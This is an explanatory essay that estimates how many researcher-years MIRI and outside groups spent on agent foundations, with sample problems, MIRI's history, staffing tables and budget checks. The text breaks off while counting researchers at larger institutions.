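# How many researcher-years went into agent foundations, and what the total says about the difficulty of its problems

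## Agent foundations, MIRI and the argument from slow progress

Agent foundations is theoretical research on how an agent should reason, decide and keep its goals when it is part of the world it reasons about. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person or a computer program. The field draws on logic, probability theory and decision theory, and its main practical purpose is AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what is good for people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, named the field and paid for much of the work. It parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, with the central problems still open. Whether this shows that the problems are extraordinarily hard, or that the people who tried were not good enough, depends on how much work they did. That work is measured in researcher-years,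 each equal to one person working full time on research for one year.

MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* why anyone worried about AI would start with theory. They described an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have found this design. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing alone could not justify trust in a system smarter than its testers, and that designers first need an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve.

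MIRI's researchers took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that lays out every possible continuation as a tree, then works backwards from the endings. Nobody can build the full tree, but the idea gave programmers the concepts they needed. Agent foundations was supposed to provide such concepts for reasoning and choice in general.

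### Three sample problems

Uncertainty about mathematical facts is the easiest to picture. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one input chute and two output chutes. A Rube Goldberg machine inside the box, a needlessly long chain of levers and ramps, drops each ball into one of the output chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory to list the possible machines and weigh them. If that person has the complete blueprint, the theory leaves no room for doubt, because it assumes that anyone who knows the premises also knows everything that follows from them. But a real person with the blueprint may still not know where the ball will come out, since tracing the whole chain takes too long. A computer is in the same position when it has to judge what a piece of software will do before running it.

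With unlimited time, such a reasoner could divide its probability among complete, contradiction-free sets of answers to every mathematical question. If its time were limited, it might keep any set that looks consistent so far and discard it once a contradiction turns up. It would still need a starting probability for each set, and in 2014 nobody had a satisfactory proposal for choosing these. No computer could even approximate one desirable candidate.

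Decisions become puzzling when others can predict or copy the decision-maker. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player's choice is held fixed, defecting always earns 1 point more. But suppose the players are a computer program and an exact copy of it. They cannot affect each other, but they run the same code and will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are therefore 2 points each or 1 point each, so cooperating is better. Standard causal reasoning still leads to defecting, because it holds the copy's move fixed.

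The problem is harder when the copy is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein ask what the program should do if its opponent matches its choice only 98% of the time. If the program may assume that its opponent will match whatever it chooses with that probability, cooperating is worth 1.96 on average and defecting 1.04. If it may not, defecting wins as before. A decision theory has to settle which calculation is right, and also what counts as a copy, such as whether the same algorithm in another programming language qualifies. A more basic problem is that a deterministic program will take exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it took the other means asking about a logically impossible world.

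The third sample is trust in a smarter successor. An AI system might rewrite itself or design its replacement. It cannot vet the replacement by working out in advance everything it would do, because a replacement it could predict that fully would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone, whose program engineers could check against the rules of engagement, with an artificial general, which runs a whole war and will come up with strategies nobody listed beforehand. The parent system has to trust its successor on general grounds. They call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

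The obvious general reason for a parent system to trust its successor is that the successor reasons as the parent does and the parent's reasoning is sound. A system that acts only on formal proof cannot use this argument. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the parent cannot prove the soundness of a successor that uses the same system. It could vouch for a successor that uses a strictly weaker system, but a self-improving agent needs a stronger one.

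Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they were tractable, meaning concrete enough to allow immediate progress, and uncrowded, meaning few other people were working on them. Problems can be tractable in this sense without being solvable within a decade. Choosing uncrowded problems also meant selecting for a small field from the start.

### MIRI's phases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to chief executive Malo Bourgon in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which it then called "Friendly AI".

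From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it held the first of its annual Singularity Summits at Stanford in May 2006, and Yudkowsky started the discussion forum LessWrong in February 2009. It turned to mathematics only in late 2012, but then moved quickly. It held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection that November, gave up the Summit in December, took its present name in January 2013, and announced in April that it would do less outreach and more mathematical research.

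The written agenda followed in December 2014, when MIRI published *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) and listed six supporting papers. MIRI introduced the name "agent foundations" only in July 2016, to distinguish the original agenda from a second one on machine learning systems. It said in *New paper* (2016) that it would now spend about half of its time on the second agenda. In 2017 MIRI changed direction again, towards engineering-heavy research that it mostly kept private and that remained its main focus until 2020. Work on agent foundations continued during this period. In 2021 and 2022, while MIRI looked for a better plan, the agent foundations team stayed the same size and MIRI did not try to expand it.

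MIRI has put policy and communications first since 2023. It explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had more hope in an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI than in a timely solution to alignment. It was still focused on policy in June 2026, when *Announcing* (2026) publicised television clips, shareable graphics and six papers from its technical governance team.

These dates suggest that "two decades" somewhat overstates the work done on agent foundations. MIRI has existed for 26 years, but agent foundations was its sole research priority for only a little over three of them, from April 2013 to July 2016. Yudkowsky and others thought about related questions before then, and the team kept working afterwards, but for most of its history MIRI put more of its effort into other things.

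### MIRI's verdicts on its own work

The bluntest admission of failure concerned the private research that MIRI began in 2017, not agent foundations as such. That research sought workable foundations for AI other than gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which developers train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares, by then executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. The same update picked out two theoretical frameworks for thinking about agents, by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year.

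Even for the 2017 project, Soares did not say whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, "the inherent difficulty of the domain", or the underlying theory. Anyone who cites his statement as evidence that the problems are difficult is choosing one of three explanations he left open.

By January 2024 MIRI was pessimistic about the whole field. Bourgon wrote that MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would move quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and added that "Not much progress has been made to date", relative to what the problem requires, including at MIRI. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky went further and believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. It should first pursue human enhancement, for example by uploading minds to computers, and let the resulting smarter people work out alignment.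 Hopes varied within MIRI, according to the same footnote, and in another footnote a colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with putting policy ahead of research in the longer run.

In June 2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic" that this kind of work would give significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI also wrote that the team had "made a true attempt". In the comments on MIRI's June newsletter, someone from the organisation wrote that the leadership did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to go on supporting it, though the commenter was glad the research existed. That December, MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

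Not everyone at MIRI considers the programme a failure. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" for its research and its influence on how others discuss agency. The same person said that a later research push, which the comment dates to 2020 and 2021, had produced "(essentially) nothing". This is an insider's opinion in a thread about donations, so it deserves somewhat less weight, but it distinguishes between the two programmes in the same way as the 2020 update.

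Most of these judgments measure the work against a deadline. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median expectation was nine years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A problem that would take ten people forty years misses that deadline by decades, but it need not be unusually hard. Being too slow to matter may be an excellent reason for an organisation to change course, but it is almost useless as a measure of difficulty. The enhancement footnote is the exception, since it concerns human ability as well as time. However, it is a bare statement of two people's belief, and Bourgon did not derive it there from MIRI's record.

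### The argument and the objection

The inference from this history to the nature of the problems runs as follows:

1. Talented people worked on the problems of agent foundations.
2. They worked hard enough, and for long enough, that success was to be expected if the problems were of ordinary difficulty and the people were able enough.
3. They did not succeed.
4. So the problems are very hard, or solving them takes greater ability than those people had.

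Difficulty here means the number of researcher-years a problem would take people of a stated level of ability, so the two halves of the conclusion, "too hard for them" and "they were not able enough", describe the same gap. They lead to quite different practical advice, however. Someone who emphasizes the difficulty will want to stop or slow AI development until the theory catches up, while someone who emphasizes the lack of ability will want to find more capable researchers, or create them.

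The argument depends mainly on premise 2, and the objection is that this premise is false. A few dozen people worked on agent foundations over two decades, many of them part-time or for only a few years, which is a small effort by the standards of science. If nobody should have expected that effort to succeed, its lack of success needs no special explanation.

The size of the effort is a confound, meaning a factor that could produce the observed result by itself, so the result can't be credited to the cause under study. Suppose one hospital loses twice as many heart patients as another. The reason could be worse surgeons, or it could be that ambulances take the sickest patients there. Until someone adjusts for how ill the patients were on arrival, the death rates are a poor guide to the surgeons' ability. Now suppose that one invented problem needs 500 researcher-years and another needs 50,000,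 and that each gets 100. Both remain unsolved. Doubling the ability of everyone working on the easier one would cut its requirement to 250, and it would still be unsolved. Because 100 researcher-years is too few in all these cases, the lack of a solution doesn't show how difficult the problems are or how able the researchers were.

A reader made a version of this objection in the comments under MIRI's 2024 update. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed original lines of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic picture of the problem. This adds another confound, because if twenty people share a mistaken assumption, their work is closer to one attempt than to twenty. The reader compared the situation to late nineteenth-century physics, where Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas of special relativity but never took the last step because they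 held on to traditional notions of space and time.

The physics example can also be used against the objection. The same reader was encouraged by Einstein, Newton and Darwin, who each moved a field forward suddenly. But if one exceptional person can do that, a low headcount is a weaker excuse for slow progress, and the failure of twenty talented people is some evidence about ability after all. A defender of premise 2 can make this argument, and can add that researchers learn how deep a problem is from partial progress, long before anyone solves it. Even if the objection works, it does not show that the problems are easy, and it removes only one reason for thinking them very hard.

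The size of the effort also depends on what counts as working on the problem, and people disagree widely about that. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post about the wider problem of aligning superintelligent AI, said that almost nobody works on it directly, and listed only a few organisations and some scattered individuals. A reply that counted much of the work on making today's models behave well put the number at a few hundred people. *PSA* had left out most of that work. An estimate for agent foundations must likewise either count only people paid to work mainly on its own problems or also include part-time, unpaid and neighbouring work.

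## How many researcher-years MIRI spent

MIRI spent roughly 40 researcher-years on agent foundations if we count only paid, mainly full-time work, and roughly 90 if we include part-time and closely related work. These totals come from MIRI's job announcements, annual reviews and appeals to donors, which usually list new researchers and the month they started. The record is good for 2014 to 2017. After that, MIRI published much less about who worked on what, so the later figures rest on assumptions and could easily be a third too high or too low.

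The narrow count covers people whom MIRI paid to work mainly on the problems in its agent foundations agenda. Each person counts from the month they started until they left or changed jobs. The broad count adds MIRI's paid part-time researchers, guests at its workshops, and theoretical work close to the agenda. Both counts leave out programming, management, forecasting and popular writing. People who worked on the same problems elsewhere or in their spare time need a separate count.

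The staff figures don't include announced hires who hadn't yet started. In September 2015 MIRI (2015) told its supporters that two more full-time researchers, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant, would join later that year. Garrabrant started in December. Bárász was still only planning to join when MIRI reviewed the year in July 2016, so the figures exclude him.

### Yudkowsky's work before 2013

Yudkowsky worked for the institute from the start, but he spent most of his time before 2013 on things other than agent foundations. Timelines lists an introduction to Bayesian reasoning in 2003, the paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" in 2004, and chapters for a book on global catastrophes in 2005. He then wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog essays on rationality, which he finished in April 2009. In February 2010 he began publishing a Harry Potter novel online. Much of this work was recruitment.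 In 2003 he hoped that a book about rationality would attract "extremely bright programmers", and MIRI later called the novel "a surprisingly effective outreach tool".

Some of the writing contained real theory, and people discussed decision theory on LessWrong, but MIRI dated the start of its research team much later, to March 2014. That month Muehlhauser, then the executive director, introduced two new researchers to local supporters and gave them this entry for their timelines: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team."

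The narrow count therefore includes no researcher-years for 2003 to 2012. The broad count includes half a researcher-year for each year through 2008 and one for each year from 2009, when MIRI began to host visiting fellows, for a total of seven. That total is a guess, but doubling it would add only seven researcher-years.

MIRI also ran technical projects in those years that had little to do with agent foundations. It worked on a programming language called Flare until 2003. From 2007 its director of research was Ben Goertzel, who led work on an AI software project called OpenCog. Google paid for eleven interns to join that project in the summer of 2008. They were trying to build an AI system, so their work should not count as research on the theory of agents. A tally based on the word "research" in job titles would include all of this work.

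### Managers, associates and guests

Soares joined as a full-time researcher in April 2014 and became executive director in June 2015. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reported that four people had joined the research team over the year, but that it had grown only from three to six because Soares had moved to a non-research role. He told donors in MIRI (2016) that he still contributed to the technical work, but that his "primary role is administrative". The narrow count includes his time only up to June 2015. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), he later handed most of his staff management to Bourgon so that he could do more research. The narrow count excludes this later work too, because by then MIRI was starting the private programme that became his main interest.

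Associates' time is harder to count. Before 2015 they were mostly unpaid collaborators, some much more active than others. After a successful fundraiser in summer 2015, MIRI began to pay researchers based at other institutions to spend "significant amounts of time" on its projects, which could mean one day a week or three. Seven people contributed as associates that year, including Vanessa Kosoy, Abram Demski and Garrabrant, before he joined the staff. The broad count includes a quarter of a year for each of them in 2015, and a third of a year for each of the six associates and interns in 2016. The narrow count excludes them, and with them some early work by people who later became central to the team.

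In 2013 MIRI held five workshops totaling 50 days, long enough to affect the count of researcher-years. If eight guests attended throughout, they put in 400 days, or 1.6 researcher-years at 250 working days a year. Eight may be too high, since MIRI named only four participants when it recalled its first workshop, in November 2012: Yudkowsky, Bárász, Marcello Herreshoff and Paul Christiano. In 2014 MIRI held just one research workshop because it wanted its staff to write up results and recruit, though eight visitors came to Berkeley for a few days or weeks each. The six workshops of summer 2015 were introductory and lasted three days each, so the guests were mostly learning the subject.

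Many participants can add up to very little research time. By early 2015, about 85 people had attended a meeting of MIRIx, a network of local groups that studied MIRI's agenda. If each spent one day on it, the total was about a third of a researcher-year.

### The machine learning agenda

Until August 2016, MIRI's technical research was almost entirely on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed five of MIRI's best recent results that year, called agent foundations "the primary focus of MIRI's research so far". From August, MIRI planned to split its time evenly between agent foundations and a second agenda, on machine learning systems. Three staff members, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, mainly took on the new agenda, with help from the associate Stuart Armstrong and from Ryan Carey, a junior researcher who joined in September. MIRI (2016) said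 that Yudkowsky and Soares would split their time between research and explanatory writing.

For the last five months of 2016, the narrow count includes half of the staff's research time. The broad count includes all of it, because work on the second agenda was also mostly theoretical. Half may be too low, since an outside survey, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), found that MIRI had changed direction less than it announced and that most of its published work was still on agent foundations. Including all of the time would add only about 1.3 researcher-years to the narrow count.

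The second agenda didn't last. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left in mid-2017. Critch also went on leave. MIRI later wrote that it had found the agenda's problems "less obviously tractable" than its others.

### Engineers and private research

In December 2017 MIRI (2017) set out to hire about ten research staff within two years, "mostly software engineers". The first two were Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. Edward Kmett, a Haskell programmer, followed in 2018. Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics, but the counts are by job, not degree. MIRI included engineers in its totals for "research staff", so those totals overstate how many theorists it had from late 2017 on.

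MIRI stopped disclosing many of its results in early 2017, and in 2020 it described its public work as "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". So a short list of papers from those years is poor evidence that few people were working. Both counts should include private work on agent foundations.

The private programme that MIRI began in 2017 is a borderline case. Its search for new foundations for AI sounds close to agent foundations, but it also involved experiments and a lot of programming in Haskell. The narrow count excludes it. The broad count includes half of the researcher-years of all research staff outside the agent foundations team from 2018 onwards, on the assumption that about half of their work was theory. MIRI's publications don't show whether the right fraction is a quarter, a half or three quarters.

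### The team from 2018 to 2024

MIRI's whole research staff averaged about 12 people in 2018, 16 in 2019 and 20 in 2020, judging from its announcements. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported a net gain of eight people in two years and a ninth due in February 2020, who would bring the total to 20. So there were 11 at the end of 2017. There were 13 in November 2018, when MIRI (2018) reported that it had added only two.

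Most of that growth was outside agent foundations. MIRI was still hiring for agent foundations in late 2018, but "at a much slower pace". It had always looked for people whose research taste closely matched its own for this work, a requirement it relaxed for the newer projects.

The likely members of the agent foundations team at the end of 2017 were Garrabrant and the four researchers who had joined that year: Demski, Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. MIRI credited its public 2018 results in this area mainly to Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat. Either of the other two may have spent much of their time on private projects, so the narrow count assumes a team of four.

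The figure for 2021 and 2022 is also four. MIRI said the team stayed the same size in those years but didn't give the size. An outside reader put MIRI's entire payroll at 11 people at the end of 2022. That count included Yudkowsky, Soares, Bourgon and the administrative staff, so the agent foundations team probably had no more than about six members, unless some were contractors.

According to MIRI (2024), its leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, before parting with it at the end of June 2024. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that dealing with the decision had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. If the same was true of his colleagues, four people did about one researcher-year of work in those six months. MIRI was also building a technical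 governance team, which had two members when Stewart described it in the newsletter that year. That team worked on regulation, and neither count includes it.

### Year by year

The low figures follow the narrow rules and the high figures the broad ones, both to the nearest half.

| Year | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0 | 0.5 | MIRI turns to Friendly AI; Yudkowsky writes on Bayesian reasoning |
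| 2004 | 0 | 0.5 | Timelines: "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" appears |
| 2005 | 0 | 0.5 | Yudkowsky writes book chapters on catastrophic risk |
| 2006 | 0 | 0.5 | First Singularity Summit; Yudkowsky mostly writes essays |
| 2007 | 0 | 0.5 | Goertzel becomes director of research; his OpenCog work doesn't count |
| 2008 | 0 | 0.5 | Yudkowsky writes the Sequences; OpenCog interns don't count |
| 2009 | 0 | 1 | LessWrong and the visiting fellows programme begin |
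| 2010 | 0 | 1 | Yudkowsky begins his novel; allowance for visiting fellows |
| 2011 | 0 | 1 | Same allowance; Muehlhauser takes over in November |
| 2012 | 0 | 1 | First research workshop, eight days in November |
| 2013 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yudkowsky is the only full-time researcher; 50 days of workshops |
| 2014 | 2 | 3.5 | MIRI: Fallenstein and Soares join in April; eight visitors |
| 2015 | 3.5 | 7 | MIRI: four fellows join, Soares leaves research; seven associates, three interns |
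| 2016 | 4.5 | 9 | MIRI: seven technical staff in September, six associates and interns; half the time on machine learning |
| 2017 | 5 | 9 | MIRI: four researchers join, two leave; Critch takes leave |
| 2018 | 4 | 9 | Assumed team of four; research staff of about 12 |
| 2019 | 4 | 11 | Same team; research staff of about 16 |
| 2020 | 4 | 13 | Same team; research staff of about 20 |
| 2021 | 4 | 7 | MIRI: team size unchanged; the private programme shrinks |
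| 2022 | 4 | 6 | Team size unchanged; payroll of 11 at the end of the year |
| 2023 | 4 | 5 | Team continues while MIRI turns to policy |
| 2024 | 1 | 2.5 | Demski: the decision process takes up research time; team leaves in June |
| Total | 40.5 | 91.5 | |

The low column has no researcher-years before 2013. It has 0.5 + 2 + 3.5 + 4.5 + 5 = 15.5 for 2013 to 2017, 6 × 4 = 24 for 2018 to 2023, and 1 for 2024. The high column has 7 for the years up to 2012, 2.5 + 3.5 + 7 + 9 + 9 = 31 for 2013 to 2017, 9 + 11 + 13 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 51 for 2018 to 2023, and 2.5 for 2024.

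The low figures for 2014 to 2017 count each month a research fellow was in post as a month of work, because MIRI's fellows held permanent full-time posts, as MIRI explained in its review of 2016. MIRI also called Yudkowsky a full-time researcher, but he was writing his novel until March 2015 and dividing his time in 2016, so his months count as half.

- In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares worked nine months each and half of Yudkowsky's year adds six, which makes 24 months.
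- In 2015 Fallenstein worked all twelve months, LaVictoire ten, Taylor and Soares five each, Critch four and Garrabrant one. With six for Yudkowsky that makes 43 months, or about 3.6 years.
- In 2016 the five fellows other than Yudkowsky spent 35 months on agent foundations up to July. They and Carey worked another 29 months from August, and half of those count. About five months for Yudkowsky bring the total to roughly 54, or 4.5 years.
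- In 2017 Garrabrant worked twelve months, Eisenstat and Herreshoff nine each, and Demski and Benson-Tilsen about six each, which makes 42. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch add nine at half credit. A rough allowance of nine for Fallenstein and Yudkowsky together completes 60 months.

The high figures for these years start by counting everyone on the research staff at full credit, which gives 2.5 people in 2014, 4.1 in 2015, 6.3 in 2016 and about 8 in 2017. Visitors, the workshop and part-time staff add about 1 in 2014. In 2015, associates add 1.75, interns 0.75 and the summer's events 0.5. In 2016, associates and interns add 2, and events and Soares's occasional research add a little under 1. In 2017, an allowance for part-time work adds 1.

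From 2018, the high figures are the sum of the team of four, half of the remaining research staff, and one researcher-year for associates such as Kosoy. For 2019 that is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. MIRI began to wind down the private programme at the end of 2020, when some of its staff left and others tried to rescue parts of it. The table includes an estimated four people for the programme in 2021 and two in 2022, again counting each as half.

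### How far the totals could move

A casual look at MIRI's history suggests roughly 50 to 100 researcher-years. The year-by-year count supports the upper end, but the lower end is a bit too high if we count only paid, mainly full-time work.

More than half of the narrow total depends on the assumption that four people worked on agent foundations after 2017. Each additional person over that period would add about six researcher-years. A team of six would raise the narrow total to about 53, and a team of three would lower it to 34. Anyone with MIRI's old staff lists could correct the team size in an afternoon, which would improve the estimate more than further argument about the early years.

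The broad total is most sensitive to the private programme, which supplies 21 of its 91.5 researcher-years. The total would be about 70 without the programme and about 112 if it were counted in full. Counting it in full would be hard to defend, because it would treat Kmett and the other engineers as agent foundations theorists.

MIRI's researchers also did a lot of work that was not strictly research. Most of the research programme's effort in 2014 went into attracting new people. In 2016 the staff spent so long drafting papers and proposals that Soares later listed this among the year's main mistakes. If a quarter of everyone's time went on such work, the narrow total would fall to about 30 researcher-years. But subtracting this time would make comparisons with other fields unfair, because a professor's year also includes drafting papers and recruiting students.

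### The check against MIRI's budgets

MIRI's spending provides a partly independent check on the number of researcher-years. The staff figures below count everyone on the research staff, whatever they worked on, but not associates, interns or managers.

| Year | Spending | Research staff | Spending per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95 million | 2.5 | $380,000 |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | 4.1 | $400,000 |
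| 2016 | $1.73 million | 6.3 | $275,000 |
| 2017 | $2.1 million | 8 | $260,000 |
| 2018 | $3.5 million | 12 | $290,000 |
| 2019 | about $6 million | 16 | $375,000 |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | 20 | $385,000 |

These sums are far above a researcher's salary because they include rent, administration, events and outreach. MIRI's plans give a fair idea of the full cost per researcher. In 2016 it expected to need $3 million to $4 million a year for 13 to 17 technical staff, or about $230,000 each. For 2020 it planned to spend $6.8 million with a research staff of 20, or $340,000 each. The cost rose partly because in 2018 MIRI ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops for computer scientists and gave raises to staff who had previously asked for low pay. In 2020 it also paid to move people out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

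From 2014 to 2018 MIRI spent $9.9 million, enough for about 43 researcher-years on all subjects at $230,000 each. The staff figures for those years add up to 33, and the difference is roughly normal for a small organisation that was also publishing books and moving to larger offices. The narrow count is 19 and the broad count 37.5, so both fit within the budget. The broad count is closer to 43 because it includes guests and part-timers, who cost MIRI much less than staff. MIRI could not also have paid for a large team that it never announced.

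The test is much weaker for later years. MIRI reported that its annual expenses between 2019 and 2023 were lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million. At $340,000 each, even that would pay for 16 researchers, five more than the total number of people on MIRI's payroll at the end of that year. Dividing the budget by the cost of a researcher would therefore badly overstate how many researchers MIRI had.

### Why the answer is not 240

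One could get a much larger figure from a public list of AI safety organisations, which lists MIRI as an agent foundations group with 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs), founded in 2000 and closed in 2024. FTEs measure staff at a given moment, counting two half-time people as one. Ten FTEs for 24 years would make 240 researcher-years.

The list's compiler estimated the figure of 10 from sources such as staff pages and published work. It is reasonable for MIRI's theorists at their most numerous, since the broad count has 11 in 2019, but it is too high to apply to every year. The compiler applied each organisation's estimate to every year when graphing the growth of the field, and agreed that the early totals were too high after someone who remembered 2015 objected. An older version of the list assumed instead that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. For MIRI that would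 mean an average of 5.5 people over 24 years, or 132 researcher-years, which is still well above the broad count.

Most of the excess comes from 2000 to 2012. Those years account for 130 of the 240 researcher-years, but MIRI employed nobody mainly to do this research then, and even the broad count is only 7. For 2013 to 2016, the multiplication gives 40, compared with 10.5 in the narrow count and 22 in the broad one. It comes near either count only for 2017 to 2023, when it gives 70, compared with 29 in the narrow count and 60 in the broad one.

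MIRI couldn't have afforded 240 researcher-years either. They would have cost $55 million at $230,000 each, or about $82 million at the later rate of $340,000. MIRI spent about $45 million in total from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2024, if its 2021 spending was near the middle of its forecast and its 2023 spending was about $6 million. That total also paid for the engineers, the workshops and the first year and a half of its campaign to halt frontier AI.

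## Researchers outside MIRI and the combined total

People outside MIRI have probably spent more time on agent foundations than MIRI did. By the end of 2026 they had put in about 54 researcher-years of paid, mainly full-time work, compared with MIRI's 40. The combined total is roughly 95 researcher-years on the narrow count and 280 on the broad one. The outside figures are much less certain than MIRI's. MIRI announced its hires, but most of the others worked alone or in groups of two or three, and often the only evidence of their numbers is one line in a survey.

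### Surveys of the field

The widest survey is the public list of AI safety organisations that gives MIRI 10 FTEs. Its compiler found the organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool, then estimated their size from their websites. By September 2025 the list had 70 technical entries, and the active ones had a total of about 620 FTEs. The list is rough. For example, it includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

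Only three active groups had the label "agent foundations": CORAL with two FTEs, Dovetail with five and Orthogonal with one. Their eight FTEs made up 1.3% of the total. A reader who works on technical safety at a university objected that the list counts people at AI safety organisations, who are far fewer than the people working on AI safety, and the compiler agreed. In agent foundations, the missing people are mostly independent researchers. The list includes a couple of people who work alone, but not John Wentworth, who has run a research programme on the subject for years.

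Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* does better here because it groups people by research agenda rather than employer. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. They named eight people under agent foundations but didn't estimate FTEs for it. Their FTE estimates for seven neighbouring theoretical agendas add up to between 9 and 63. These estimates are less useful than the names. Six of the seven are "1-10", which is why the range is so wide, and the sum counts Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell twice because both appear under two agendas.

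### CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal

CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, works on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to build a mathematical theory of agents from machine learning theory and then prove that particular alignment methods work under stated assumptions. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to add a third researcher to a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel. The appeal raised nothing. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, or $200,000 per researcher. This is close to MIRI's cost per researcher in 2016, which makes the headcount believable.

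CORAL started in 2017, according to the public list. The narrow count assumes one full-time researcher until 2022 and two since then, for 14 researcher-years. The broad count assumes that the second researcher started in 2019 and adds a third researcher from 2025, because Arb Research estimated three FTEs. That total is 20 researcher-years.

A count could easily include Kosoy several times. Kosoy leads research at CORAL, directs AI research at an organisation called ALTER, and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, but describes all of this research as "one and the same". MIRI also funded Kosoy, and its broad total includes about 6.5 researcher-years since 2018 for associates such as Kosoy, so the combined total subtracts those years.

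Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads Dovetail. Its members study questions such as what behaviour and internal structure agents share when some process selects them. The list's figure of five FTEs looks high for a group that relies on short fellowships. In 2026 Dovetail offered paid ten-week fellowships, full-time or part-time. A full-time fellow therefore contributes about a fifth of a researcher-year, and spends roughly six of the ten weeks learning enough to see how the concepts relate to the research problems. The narrow count includes only Altair, since 2022, and Alfred Harwood, who has run the fellowship with Altair and is counted since 2025, for a total of 7 researcher-years. The broad count rises from one person in 2022 to the full five in 2025 and 2026, for a total of 15.

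Orthogonal, a European nonprofit that started in 2023, wanted to write an AI's goal entirely in formal mathematics, so that nothing would depend on how the AI interpreted human concepts. When it launched, Orthogonal expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment" within "months to years". Its main project had perhaps three people in 2023 and, according to the list, one by 2025. Through the end of 2025, Orthogonal adds 3 researcher-years to the narrow count and 6 to the broad one.

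### Independent researchers

Wentworth and Lorell work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds modelling the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. If this is right, people might be able to find their own concepts inside an AI system. Assuming Wentworth has worked full time since 2020 and Lorell since 2023, they have done 11 researcher-years together. The broad count also includes one researcher-year of work by collaborators for each year from 2023, which brings the total to 15.

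The count outside MIRI also includes MIRI's former team from July 2024. Arb Research still listed Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat under agent foundations in 2025. If two of the team worked full time from July 2024 to the end of 2026, they would add 5 researcher-years, and four would add 10. A commenter under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter complained that the field still had no institutional home, although there was now a network called AFFINE. Another commenter thought that individuals following their own agendas would probably do better anyway.

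The remaining independents are the hardest to count. In 2023 about six people were working on small theoretical projects, such as defining the boundary between an agent and its environment. The narrow count includes two full-time researchers a year since 2022, or 10 researcher-years, and the broad count includes five, or 25. Before 2022, much of this work was unpaid writing on LessWrong. Twenty people who each spend two hours a week on a subject amount to one full-time researcher. The broad count includes one such full-time equivalent for every year from 2009 to 2021, which brings its total for independents to 38 researcher-years.

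### Larger institutions and close neighbours

The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, has 10 FTEs on the public list under miscellaneous safety research. Most of its researchers didn't study the theory of agents, so multiplying 10 by the institute's 19 years, which gives 190 researcher-years, would overcount. Stuart Armstrong, who was also a MIRI associate, did study it. The broad count includes 10 researcher-years for the institute, based on one person working for ten years, and the narrow count includes none.

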